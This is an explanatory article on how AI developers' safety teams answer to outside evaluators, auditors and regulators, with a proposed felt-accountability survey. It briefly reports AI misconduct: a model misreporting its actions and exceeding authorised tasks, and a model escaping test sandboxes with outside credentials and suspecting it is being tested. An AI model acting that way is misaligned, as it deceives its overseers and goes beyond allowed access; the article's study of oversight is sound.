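# Accountability of AI developers' internal safety teams to external auditors and regulators

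## What it means for a safety team to answer to outsiders

Companies that develop the most capable AI models employ internal safety teams to find out how those models could do harm. These teams test models, build safeguards, and advise on whether the company may train, use or release a system. Non-profit research groups, government institutes, and regulators acting under new laws in California and the European Union have begun to examine their work. Accountability here means that team members have to explain their decisions to someone who can question and judge them. Whether team members expect to explain their decisions may not match whether a rule obliges them to, and much of the practical difficulty comes from that mismatch.

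A safety team that answers to outsiders has to explain decisions like the one OpenAI made on 28 September 2026, when it shelved its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour in Astra than in its predecessor. In some tests Astra misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

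That bar reflects several judgements about which tests to use, how much deception was too much, and how to weigh a delay against a launch. In this case the decision was not to launch, and the head of the team explained it to a newspaper. If slightly better results had led to a launch, the same judgements would have needed explaining just as much, but it is less clear who could have obtained the explanation.

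Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommended safeguards, the company's leadership approved or rejected them, and a board committee oversaw those decisions. OpenAI has since reworked its safety rules, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026, but the group and the committee both appear in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026. A model now has to pass one safety review before employees may use it for practical work and another before its public release. OpenAI says only that the advisory group "may" review these determinations, so a particular test result need not reach the group.

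An internal audit function would also question the safety team. This office checks a company's governance and controls and reports directly to the board, so it does not depend on the managers whose work it checks. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) explain that such an office in an AI company could interview staff and examine incident records, the gates a model must pass before release, and the rules for overriding them. Listed companies and banks have had internal auditors for decades, but Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that any assurance at AI developers yet covers company-wide governance.

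### Evaluators, auditors and regulators

All of these questioners work for the company or report to its board. The outsiders most likely to deal with a safety team at present are evaluators, organisations that test models or examine a developer's safety practices. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four of them, partly to support a pledge it had made to the White House. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the work. Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, concentrating on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, which is the task closest to judging the safety team itself. The evaluators may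 get source code, training data and discussions with the engineers responsible, depending on what an evaluation needs.

An evaluator can demand only what its agreement grants. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually give access through one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

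An auditor works to a stated standard. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic examination of evidence by a qualified party, which then gives assurance that the company's information is accurate or that the company meets the standard. They use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation behind it, and "verification" for confirming that a particular claim is true. They want auditors of AI developers to see governance records and interview staff, but auditing of this kind is still mostly a proposal. They define four levels of assurance, of which the lowest corresponds to the best current practice and the top two are, in their view, not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level.

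A regulator is a public body with legal authority over the developer, and it can typically demand documents. According to a May 2026 summary in CIO Dive, California's law requires developers to disclose their protocols for managing risk, while the EU's code of practice calls for technical documentation that officials can review.

The three would probably ask different questions about a decision like the one on Astra. An evaluator would ask how often the model misreports its actions and whether monitoring would catch it. An auditor would ask for records showing that the company held back models below a certain bar, as it says it does. A regulator would check whether the company had filed what the law requires and followed what it filed. One body can move between these roles, though. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, but it acts as an evaluator when it tests a model before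 release.

### The parts of an accountability relationship

Outsiders can have opinions about a safety team without holding it to account. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public-administration scholar Mark Bovens gave a narrow definition of accountability that many later writers have built on. It describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, his word for the account holder. The actor must explain and justify some conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Anyone setting up an accountability arrangement can use this definition to specify who answers to whom, for what, and with what possible consequence.

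Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences. Some think that explaining and being judged is enough. Bovens includes consequences because an account without them is only non-committal information. But he avoids the word "sanction" because it would exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress. For him, bad publicity counts, and so does an obligation that the actor took on voluntarily. On this reading, METR can hold OpenAI to account without the power to fine it, because a critical report is a consequence. That accountability is weaker if OpenAI can delay the report or narrow its scope.

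Transparency alone does not make a safety team answerable to outsiders, since a company can publish a great deal without owing anyone a reply. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise needed to design and deploy a novel chemical or biological weapon. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* examined the published evidence for that conclusion and found that most of it rested on exercises in which people tried to get useful help from the model. When the next version came out, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the model had not crossed the threshold, but wanted to know what higher score would have crossed it. An account holder would put this sort of question to the safety team, but neither reviewer could require an answer.

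Anthropic went beyond publication with a risk report in April 2026. It arranged for some external reviewers to see the passages it had redacted from the public version and asked them to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. This gave identified reviewers a specific decision to judge, although commenting on a document is a weaker form of accountability than questioning the people who made the decision.

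Technical testing also differs in that it examines the model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the UK institute, METR and Frontier Design all tested the model underlying Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. Anthropic ran its own tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an enclosed computing environment), using more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, against 39% for Mythos 5. Somebody still had to decide what 3.1% meant for the release. That decision was harder because the new model said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and it might behave differently outside tests. An outside tester can produce such a figure without speaking to the person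 who interprets it.

Legal liability can also leave the safety team out. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reported that Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 and asked a court to stop it from deploying new models without external safety verification. California sued in November, alleging 80 incidents of "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. Courts are forums in Bovens's scheme, so an engineer who testifies is answering to one. But a company can win, lose or settle a case without the people who set the release threshold having to explain anything. Conversely, a team sometimes answers probing questions from an evaluator that has no legal claim against the company.

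### The company's duty and the employee's judgement

The new laws place their duties on companies. OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the EU's rules and OpenAI OpCo LLC with California's, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is separate from its Preparedness Framework, and the two may define catastrophic risk differently. Safety staff could therefore follow one document while the company answers to regulators under the other.

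Bovens uses the term "the problem of many hands" for the difficulty outsiders have in telling who contributed what to a decision that passed through many people. He lists four ways a forum can deal with it. The forum can treat the organisation as a single actor, or let the person at the top answer for everyone, as Jain did for Astra. It can pick any member to answer for the whole organisation, which he thinks suits only small collegiate bodies. Or it can ask each person to answer for their own contribution, as a medical tribunal does with a doctor. Courts and administrative bodies often take the first approach because it doesn't require them to work out who did what.

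Placing the legal duty on the company is sensible for assigning a fine, but it does little to improve the safety team's judgement. A regulator's request may go to the legal department, and a lawyer may answer it from the files. The researcher who decided that a test result was acceptable might never hear of it. Meanwhile, Brundage and colleagues point to pressure inside companies on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead. If a researcher expects to answer only to a manager with a release date, the company's legal duty probably does little to change how the researcher reads the result.

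### Felt accountability

Psychologists who study organisations use the term "felt accountability" for a person's own perception of being accountable. *An accountability account* (Hall, Frink and Buckley, 2015) traces the research back to studies of negotiation in the early 1970s and gives most of the credit for its theory to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. He argued in the 1980s that people care about their standing with others and so prepare to defend what they do. Accountability therefore depends more on a person's beliefs than on their actual circumstances. A person can feel accountable even if no evaluation takes place, as long as they think one might, believe they may have to explain themselves, and see some reward or penalty depending on it. Two employees under the same law can therefore feel accountable to very different degrees.

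The idea of felt accountability reached the study of government later. In *Toward a Public Administration Theory of Felt Accountability*, Overman and Schillemans (2022) complained that research on public accountability dealt overwhelmingly with organisations, although accountability mechanisms work properly only when individuals believe that someone will hold them to account. This point is easily lost, even in Bovens's own wording. In *Public Accountability*, Bovens (2005) wrote that the actor "feels" an obligation to explain, but his 2007 definition replaced "feels" with "has".

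*Understanding Felt Accountability* (Schillemans, Overman and colleagues, 2021) divides felt accountability into three parts: expectation, legitimacy and expertise. A person expects to have to explain substantive decisions, believes that the account holder is entitled to ask and that its scrutiny is proper, and believes that it knows enough to judge the work. Members of a safety team therefore feel accountable to an outsider when they expect to have to explain their decisions to it and consider it both entitled to ask and competent to judge the answer.

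Expecting scrutiny, accepting it as legitimate and trusting the scrutineer's expertise do not always go together. A safety researcher might expect questions from a regulator and accept its right to ask them, yet doubt that its officials could tell a good evaluation from a poor one. The same researcher might respect METR's knowledge but never expect METR to ask about a release decision. Drawing on earlier literature, Schillemans and colleagues suggest that the worst combination is a strong expectation of scrutiny by a body that seems neither legitimate nor expert, which they predict could lead to gaming, lying and obstruction. In a 2017 interview with Government Executive, Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement and that people need to believe they will answer to an audience they respect.

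Almost none of this research concerns AI companies. Its subjects are mostly civil servants, managers and volunteers in laboratory experiments, many of them students. Schillemans and colleagues surveyed 498 heads of public agencies in seven countries. *A validated measurement for felt relational accountability in the public sector* (Overman, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2021) presents a questionnaire developed from the same three ideas. That work drew on 2,702 public employees, according to Accountable Governance's *Theoretical and conceptual work*. A more recent paper, *The Emotional Backlash of Public Accountability* (Overman, Neo and Hall, 2026), is about police officers.

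The difference matters most for expectation and legitimacy. An agency head answers to a ministry that stands above the agency and can change its tasks and powers. An evaluator stands outside the developer's hierarchy and often depends on the developer for access, so staff have less reason to take the evaluator's authority for granted. Expertise seems more likely to carry over. Schillemans and colleagues included it because ministries often understand an agency's specialised work less well than the agency does, and a safety team likewise knows more about its own model than nearly anyone who might question it.

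## Measuring whether safety staff expect to justify their decisions

Asking safety staff is the obvious way to find out whether they expect to explain their decisions to an outsider. Public administration researchers have a tested questionnaire for this, but it needs several changes to make sense at an AI developer.

### The felt relational accountability scale

Overman and colleagues developed the questionnaire for the Dutch public sector and call it a measure of felt relational accountability. Psychologists already had a scale for felt accountability, which Wayne Hochwarter and colleagues published in 2007. Schillemans and colleagues point out that it barely covers what people think of whoever is judging them (the account holder). The newer scale therefore keeps some of Hochwarter's questions and adds others about the account holder.

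The version for heads of public agencies has nine statements, each scored from 1 to 7. Two are about expectation, for example that the parent department (the ministry above the agency) "holds me accountable for all of my decisions". Three are about legitimacy, such as whether being accountable to that department is a good thing. Four are about expertise, including whether the department gives constructive feedback and knows enough about the work to evaluate it.

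The researchers validated the scale in two surveys. In November 2016 they surveyed employees of municipalities, provinces and the police, and adjusted the scale to fit the 1,983 responses. In February 2017 they tested the adjusted scale on employees of ministries and executive agencies, and received 1,256 responses. Using a second sample guards against a scale that fits the first only by chance. Just over a third of the people invited replied to each survey. The published validation covers 2,702 employees, fewer than the 3,239 who responded, presumably because some questionnaires were incomplete.

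A scale is reliable if statements about the same thing get similar answers. Researchers express reliability as a number up to 1 and usually want at least 0.7. In the later survey of agency heads, it was 0.70 for expectation, 0.76 for expertise and 0.65 for legitimacy, so the legitimacy scale was the least reliable. Even a reliable scale doesn't show that people who score high behave differently from people who score low.

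The three scores should be reported separately. Among the agency heads whom Schillemans and colleagues surveyed, correlations between the scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.51, so even the closest pair shared only about a quarter of their variation. The expectation score can also be higher or lower than the expertise score. Respondents at museums scored 5.15 on expectation and 3.79 on expertise, while respondents at transnational European organisations scored 2.67 and 3.42. A single total would not show whether people expect few questions or expect questions from a body they think knows little.

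### Rewording the statements for a safety team

Each set of questions should name one account holder and one type of decision. If the survey asks about "external oversight", one researcher may think of a regulator and another of METR. Overman, Schillemans and colleagues avoided this in *Comparing Governance, Agencies and Accountability in Seven Countries* by asking only about the parent department and, in several statements, about the agency's most important task. For a safety team, the decision might be whether a model's test results are good enough for it to move towards release. Staff who deal with two external account holders would answer the set once for each.

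The agency heads answered on behalf of their organisations. Safety staff should answer for themselves, since otherwise they may simply report what the company's lawyers have told them about its duties. A reworded set could look like this, with the account holder's name in place of X:

| Dimension | Statement, rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) |
|---|---|
| Expectation | X will ask me to explain my judgement that test results were good enough. |
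| Expectation | I expect to answer to X for every judgement of this kind. |
| Legitimacy | It is right that X examines these judgements. |
| Legitimacy | If X changes its view of what good testing requires, we should respond to that. |
| Legitimacy | I am willing to spend time helping X reach a sound conclusion. |
| Expertise | X judges our tests by standards I can understand. |
| Expertise | X gives feedback that improves our work. |
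| Expertise | X makes clear what it thinks, including where it is unsure. |
| Expertise | X knows enough about the technical side of our work to judge it. |

The legitimacy statements needed the most rewriting. Agency heads rated whether they "just have to comply" when the department changes its views. This makes sense for a ministry, but a safety researcher could think it entirely proper for METR to ask questions and still see no duty to obey it. The original also mentions working in the department's interest, which is an odd expectation for people under independent examination. One of the original expertise statements gives credit for unambiguous opinions, which could penalise an evaluator for being honest about uncertain results.

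Some statements assume that staff have already dealt with external auditors or regulators, so staff also need a "no dealings yet" option. Many may choose it for the feedback statement before a first review.

The Dutch validation covers only the old wording, and a safety team of 40 is far too small to validate the new one, so several developers would have to pool their answers. Until they do, it is safer to compare scores within one team, between account holders or over time, than to compare them with scores from civil servants. *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026), a study of software developers at Microsoft, tested its questionnaire on 40 people and excluded them from the analysis. Doing the same with a safety team of 40 would leave no one to survey, so former safety staff are probably better for the trial.

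An independent body such as a university should collect the answers, rather than the developer, auditor or regulator. Staff may not want to tell their employer that its safety decisions get no outside scrutiny, and they may be just as reluctant to tell an auditor that it doesn't understand their work. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit, worked with Coventry University to develop a survey of employees at six AI developers. Employees can use their own devices and skip any question, including where they work. To keep out impostors, the survey includes trivial questions that only an insider could answer. AIWI promises to collect no metadata, yet it also describes monitoring metadata on survey completion to catch bogus answers, and staff worried about exposure may well notice the inconsistency.

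In a small team, published averages can reveal how a few people answered even when names are removed. Suppose a report gives an average of 6.0 for all 28 respondents and 6.2 for the 25 who are not managers. Anyone can then work out that the three managers averaged about 4.3. The collector should publish no results for small groups (fewer than ten, say) and no pair of results from which a reader could calculate a small group's average. It is also best to leave job titles and length of service out of the questionnaire.

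The survey should run with the same wording before the developer announces a review and after the review has ended. If respondents choose a private code, whoever collects the answers can match each person's two sets without knowing who they are. Asking about an outside body that is not conducting the review also helps. If staff more strongly expect to justify their decisions to both that body and the reviewer, something other than the review may be responsible, such as a new law or a scandal.

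### A worked example

The scores in this example are invented. Twenty-eight of a safety team's 40 members respond. They rate a legally required auditor and a non-profit evaluator that works under a voluntary agreement.

| Account holder | Expectation | Legitimacy | Expertise | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legally required auditor | 6.0 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| Non-profit evaluator | 4.5 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

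By average score, staff feel more accountable to the evaluator, but they are much surer that the auditor will ask them to explain themselves. They doubt that the auditor could judge their answers, so it might hire people who have done this kind of testing. The evaluator already has the team's respect but needs to make staff more certain that it will question them. An auditor that scored 4.4 on everything would have the same average as this one but would need different advice.

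The average also depends on an arbitrary choice between averaging the three dimensions and averaging the nine statements. Averaging the statements gives expertise more weight, because four of the nine concern it, and results in 4.1 for the auditor and 5.5 for the evaluator.

The auditor's scores come close to the combination that Schillemans and colleagues warn against, in which people expect questions but doubt both the auditor's right to ask and its competence. The agency heads, by comparison, averaged 5.7, 5.1 and 4.6. The collector can't tell from team averages whether the same people hold all three views, and should count the individuals who do.

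With only 28 answers, the averages are uncertain. The usual 95% margin of error is the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual answers) divided by the square root of the number of answers, then multiplied by a factor that is about 2.05 for a sample of this size. Borrowing the agency heads' standard deviation of 1.16 for expectation gives:

2.05 × 1.16 / √28 = 0.45

The auditor's expectation score is therefore 6.0, give or take 0.45. The formula for this margin is meant for a sample from a very large population, but the 28 staff are most of a team of 40. Correcting for the small population multiplies the margin by √(1 − 28/40), or 0.55, reducing it to 0.25. The same correction reduces the margin for legitimacy from 0.47 to 0.26 and the margin for expertise from 0.44 to 0.24. The auditor's and evaluator's scores differ by at least 1.4 points on every dimension, well beyond these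 margins.

The corrected margin suits a claim about what these 40 people think now. The larger, uncorrected margin suits a claim about how staff elsewhere would regard this auditor, or how this team would after hiring more people. Change is harder to measure. If 28 people answer again after the review and the collector can't match their answers to their earlier ones, the average would have to move by about 0.6 to be distinguishable from sampling error, using the uncorrected margin.

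### Why the answers can mislead

Both margins assume that the 12 people who did not answer resemble the 28 who did. If the 12 would have averaged 4.0 on expectation, the average for the whole team is 5.4, which lies outside even the uncorrected range. If nothing is known about the 12, the team's average could be anywhere from 4.5 to 6.3. Getting a few more replies would probably improve the estimate more than any refinement of the formula.

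Non-response is unlikely to be random, because the people most afraid of their employer may keep quiet, and so may those who think outside review is pointless. Choudhuri and colleagues invited 8,000 developers at Microsoft to take a survey, received 1,193 responses and could analyse 448. They acknowledge that developers with strong views about AI may have been more likely to reply. They excluded 412 responses, most of the exclusions, because the answers to open questions were empty or useless. A safety-team survey should therefore count people's ratings even when their written answers are missing or unusable.

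*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) gives several reasons why staff who do reply might censor themselves with outside reviewers. They may worry about breaching confidentiality agreements, and people are more inclined to be dishonest as a group when they share a reward, such as a rise in the company's value. A review could also show that the company knew about a harm and did too little, which might establish negligence in court. The paper recommends anonymous surveys and private interviews. OpenAI has dismissed safety researchers in the past, so staff have reason to ask who will see their answers. Staff may also hold back before any outsider is involved. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a study in which AI workers kept safety concerns to themselves for fear of damaging their reputations.

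Some survey answers will be too agreeable, because safety researchers can easily endorse outside scrutiny and would sound bad opposing it. *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023) surveyed 51 people from AI companies, universities and civil society, who on average agreed with all 50 statements about what developers should do. Third-party audits of models had 98% support. Such agreement does little to identify who expects to justify their decisions, because people can support audits without expecting an auditor ever to ask about their own work.

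The survey itself may raise the expectation it measures. Someone who had never thought about explaining a test result to an auditor will think about it after rating nine statements on the subject. This could explain part of a rise between two rounds, which is another reason to ask about a second outsider.

### Signs in the team's own records

Staff may answer sincerely and still act differently on a busy day before a launch. People who expect to explain a decision should prepare for it, and some of that preparation leaves a record. The collector could take the team's last 20 judgements about releases and compare the date of each with the date its reasons were first written down. Reasons written beforehand suggest that the author expected questions. If the reasons were written only after an evaluator asked for them, they may be a defence of a decision already made.

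The file's contents matter as well as its date. They can show whether the team set the passing mark before it saw the results, and whether it recorded the best argument against the decision or any sign that someone changed their mind while writing. If the team scores 6.0 on expecting to justify its decisions but wrote down its reasons in advance for only six of the 20 judgements, the score needs explaining.

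Records can also be a misleading measure of how accountable staff feel. *Accountability Capture* (2025) surveyed 100 professionals who manage, build or use algorithmic systems about how demands for accountability, from inside and outside their organisations, affect the records they keep. A team may keep detailed records only because a rule requires them. Staff who expect a court to read their notes may write less down, so a team that feels very accountable could still keep few records.

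Interviews and observation can help tell these cases apart. Overman and colleagues studied police officers' emotional reactions to accountability through 12 interviews and 98 hours of observation in the Netherlands and the United States. Spending a few days watching a safety team prepare a release decision would probably reveal things missing from both the ratings and the files.

### What is known about staff at AI developers

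As of December 2026, no published survey appears to measure whether AI safety staff feel accountable to outside evaluators, auditors or regulators. The nearest is the Microsoft study by Choudhuri and colleagues, which included a single question, based on Hochwarter's scale, about how responsible developers felt for the outcome of a task. Developers who felt more accountable were less willing to let an AI tool produce the work, with the odds falling by about 18% for each standard deviation increase in accountability. They remained open to the tool's suggestions. Accountability had no clear link with the overall level of autonomy that developers would grant AI.

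This fits the idea that people who expect to answer for something want to check it themselves. But the data were collected at a single point in time, so they can't show causation. The participants were software developers, and the question did not concern outsiders. An earlier survey of Microsoft developers, *AI Where It Matters* (2025), also drew on the felt accountability scale to study where developers wanted help from AI.

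AIWI's survey covers the relevant companies. AIWI asks employees what concerns they could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how their company evaluates concerns and what channels they have for disclosing them. It plans to publish a report, and the results would help show how much fear distorts other surveys. However, expecting to be able to raise a concern is different from expecting to have to justify a decision.

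The remaining evidence is indirect. In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies, some of them anonymous, wrote in an open letter reported by Computer Weekly that the companies had only weak obligations to share safety information with governments and none to share it with civil society. They also wrote that confidentiality agreements kept staff from voicing concerns. The letter touches on outside accountability, but it describes the companies' duties before the newer laws.

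Employees have since become more outspoken. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) drew on accounts from a dozen employees at several developers after the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic. One colleague wrote in a group chat that Coxon had said "what we've all been saying". Others were discussing the risks in encrypted chats and at private dinners, conversations that an employer's survey would be unlikely to capture. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* describes 30 cases of anonymous disclosure between March 2025 and February 2026, 16 of them about AI safety. Because AIWI selected the cases, they don't show how common such concerns are.

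The largest show of opinion is "Pacing the Frontier", a statement by employees of AI developers published on 28 July 2026. It asks the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A copy of the signatures made that day lists 1,134 (akrolsmir 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 on 2 August.

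Of the people who signed the open letter from frontier lab employees on its first day, 267, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic soon endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. If so many people preferred anonymity for a statement their employers could support, a survey that asks them to criticise an auditor or a manager will need to strongly protect respondents' anonymity.

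The letter is otherwise weak evidence about accountability. The signatories chose themselves, they include senior executives as well as safety staff, and nobody asked the employees who did not sign. They endorsed giving government the power to slow the industry, but someone could strongly support that without ever expecting an official to ask why they accepted a particular test result.

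## Legal powers compared with legitimacy and expertise

A regulator can fine an AI developer, whereas an evaluator such as METR can do little more than criticise it in public or stop working with it. Safety staff might still answer METR more carefully than the regulator if they respect its expertise more. Anyone setting up outside scrutiny therefore has to decide how much effort to put into getting legal powers and how much into finding people the safety staff will respect.

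Some scholars think that people answer to whoever can punish them. An overseer usually knows less than the people it oversees, so on this view it has to monitor them and penalise bad conduct. Others, including Tetlock, think people need an audience they respect. Some add that threats do damage, because people tend to resist when they feel that someone is taking away their freedom. Schillemans and colleagues call the two camps the "sanctions lobby" and the "motivation lobby", names they take from a 2012 book by Bergsteiner.

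Researchers can test the disagreement between the two camps. If punishment matters most, they should find that people deal first with a body that can punish them, even if those people have little respect for it. If respect matters most, an expert body without legal powers should be about as effective as one with them, and a body that makes threats should lose some legitimacy.

### What agency heads said about their ministries

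The largest test of the idea that threats reduce legitimacy is the survey by Schillemans and colleagues. Between May and December 2017, they invited the heads of 1,096 public agencies in Australia, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom to take part. They received 661 responses, 496 of them complete (the paper also gives its sample as 498). The response rate ranged from 28% in the United Kingdom to 60% in Denmark.

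Agency heads most strongly expected to have to explain their decisions to the ministry above them, rating this expectation 5.73 out of 7 on average. They rated the ministry's legitimacy 5.13 and its expertise 4.61, the latter not far above the neutral score of 4.

The researchers then looked for features of the relationship that were associated with higher scores. They asked which of seven sanctions and rewards the ministry could use and how likely it was to use them. They also asked how often the ministry received information about the agency's most important task, and how often the two sides were in contact. They used public records to determine whether each agency was a legal entity separate from the state, which puts it at a greater formal distance from the ministry.

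| Score | Credible sanctions or rewards | Regular reporting | Frequent contact | Separate legal entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 0.340 (0.116) | 0.336 (0.136) | 0.153 (0.078) | −0.882 (0.589) |
| Legitimacy | 0.648 (0.105) | 0.293 (0.121) | 0.048 (0.077) | −0.267 (0.352) |
| Expertise | 0.250 (0.117) | 0.390 (0.134) | −0.034 (0.076) | −0.241 (0.458) |

Each figure is a regression coefficient, with its standard error in brackets. It is the difference in score associated with a one-point difference in the feature, among agencies alike in the other respects the researchers measured. Credible sanctions and regular reporting were associated with higher scores on all three dimensions. The researchers found no significant effect of contact or legal type.

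The features have different scales, so the coefficients are easier to compare when multiplied by each feature's standard deviation. For credible sanctions, the standard deviation was 0.53. An agency head who rated sanctions that much more credible would score about 0.34 points higher on legitimacy (0.648 × 0.53), 0.18 higher on expectation and 0.13 higher on expertise. The same calculation for reporting gives 0.16, 0.18 and 0.21. These differences are modest on a seven-point scale.

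The two null results are weaker evidence than they seem. The standard error for legal type is so large that separate legal status could go with an expectation score two points lower or slightly higher. Every agency in the survey was also under a ministry with formal authority over it, so the survey compared only closer and more distant legal arrangements. It can't show what happens when an account holder has no legal authority, as is the case for most evaluators of AI models.

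The link between contact and expectation only just misses statistical significance. Agencies that were often in contact with their ministry also tended to report to it often (the correlation was 0.67), so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from the reports and how much from the conversations around them. The survey therefore doesn't show that meetings between a developer's safety staff and their evaluators are unnecessary.

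### Why sanctions and legitimacy might go together

Schillemans and colleagues expected credible sanctions to raise expectation and lower legitimacy. Instead, credible sanctions were associated with higher legitimacy, and this was the strongest link they found with sanctions. Yet only 2.2% to 6.1% of agency heads, depending on the type of sanction, said that the ministry had used it.

The researchers suggest that a ministry shows an agency that the agency's work matters when it asks for information and is clearly prepared to act on it. If so, agency heads respond to the attention as well as the threat. The scale also includes rewards, so a high score may partly reflect the hope of a larger budget or a promotion.

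Some of the apparent link between sanctions and legitimacy may be a link between sanctions and obedience, because of how the questionnaire measured legitimacy. One of its three legitimacy statements was that when the ministry changes its views, "we just have to comply". An agency head who fears losing money could agree with that and still think the ministry's scrutiny is improper.

The causation could also run the other way. Agency heads who respect their ministry may send it more reports than it demands and may more readily believe that it would act. Nearly all the measures came from the same people in the same survey, so an agency head's general feelings about the ministry could influence every answer. The researchers ran a standard statistical check for this and found no sign that one common factor dominated, but the check can miss subtler distortions.

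The survey is also of limited help in choosing between power and respect, because legitimacy and expertise, like expectation, are outcomes in its regressions. The researchers examined which factors were associated with respect for a ministry, but did not test how respect affects an agency's decisions. The survey therefore does not directly support the motivation lobby. It only weakens the lobby's warning that credible sanctions will undermine legitimacy.

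The survey also leaves largely unexplained why agency heads think some account holders understand their work better than others. The measured features, including sanctions, reports, legal form, country and policy field, together accounted for 18% of the variation in expertise scores, compared with 39% for legitimacy.

### Which account holder people answer first

A ministry usually has both legal power and some expertise, so their effects are hard to separate in a survey. A conjoint experiment can separate them. Researchers describe two or more options to each participant, assign each option's features at random, and ask the participant to choose. Because of the random assignment, a feature that makes an option more popular across many choices must have some effect of its own.

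Suppose safety staff have time to answer only one of two requests before a launch. The body behind each request may or may not be able to delay the launch, and may or may not employ people who have built similar tests. After several hundred such choices, staff have picked requests backed by a power to delay 60% of the time and requests without it 40% of the time. The effect of the power is then 20 percentage points, averaged over bodies with and without expertise. (These numbers are invented.)

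Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen (2022), in *Management of Multiple Accountabilities Through Setting Priorities*, ran an experiment in which civil servants in the United Kingdom and the Netherlands had to decide which account holder's demands to put first. The threat of a sanction was consistently the most important influence. The account holder's expertise and its relationship with the civil servant also mattered, but how much depended largely on the context.

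The experiment supports the case for sanctions better than the survey does, because random assignment allows a causal claim. Its main weakness is that the choices were hypothetical. The ranking also depends on how the researchers described each feature, since a severe threat outweighs slight expertise more easily than a mild threat outweighs deep expertise. The experiment also measured priority rather than candour or better judgement, and a civil servant who answers the most threatening body first may still give it a guarded or self-serving answer.

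In their short summary on Accountable Governance, the researchers describe the strongest influence as "anticipated consequences". This term is broader than legal sanctions and would include a critical report from an evaluator.

In *Making nonpunitive accountability matter*, Schillemans and Aleksovska (2025) studied what happens when punishment is absent, using a conjoint experiment (N = 761) on the decisions of administrative leaders in Denmark under varying conditions. They had proposed three possible kinds of motivation: extrinsic (what a person gets out of it), intrinsic (caring about the task itself) and relational (caring about the relationship with the account holder). A combination of extrinsic and relational motivation explained the leaders' decisions.

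This result is encouraging for evaluators without legal powers, though it doesn't fully support either side. A good relationship had some effect even without a threat, but so did self-interest. An evaluator that relies on staff caring about safety may be relying on the motivation for which this experiment provided the least evidence. It would probably do better to also offer something staff want, such as credit in a published report or findings they can use to argue for more testing time.

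Bad publicity is another consequence that doesn't require legal powers. *When do bureaucrats respond to external demands?* used a choice experiment at EU agencies, followed by interviews, to examine how the source and subject of a demand affected the priority staff gave it. Adverse media attention made staff more responsive to technical and moral demands, but not to demands about performance or legal procedure. An evaluator's complaint about a flawed test is a technical demand, so publicity might make a developer's staff more responsive to it even though the law doesn't require them to act.

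### When account holders want different things

A developer that answers to several account holders may find that they disagree. Schillemans, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Conflictual Accountability*, used the same seven-country survey to find out how common this is. They gave agency heads a list of 18 possible account holders, including the ministry, and asked how relevant each was to the agency's most important task. Almost all considered the ministry the most important and most of the others at least fairly relevant.

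Only about half of the 538 agency heads who replied saw conflict between their account holders' views, so having many account holders did not necessarily mean having conflicting ones. Heads of larger agencies and of agencies with regulatory tasks saw more conflict.

Agency heads who saw conflict said that their ministries sent more senior people to meetings. They also reported more contact with outside groups and more effort to gather information before decisions. Some of this sounds healthy, since a person criticized from two sides has a reason to study both. But conflict accounted for only about 4% of the variation left after allowing for country, legal type and task. The findings also rest on agency heads' reports about themselves and their ministries, so they can't establish that conflict caused the extra effort.

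*Dissecting multiple accountabilities* (Aleksovska and Schillemans, 2022) used a vignette experiment to test cause and effect. Participants read different versions of a short, realistic scenario and said what they would do. The versions varied the number of account holders separately from the conflict between their demands. Among 270 Dutch regulators, both factors affected how likely people were to seek help and to procrastinate, but conflicting demands had the stronger effect.

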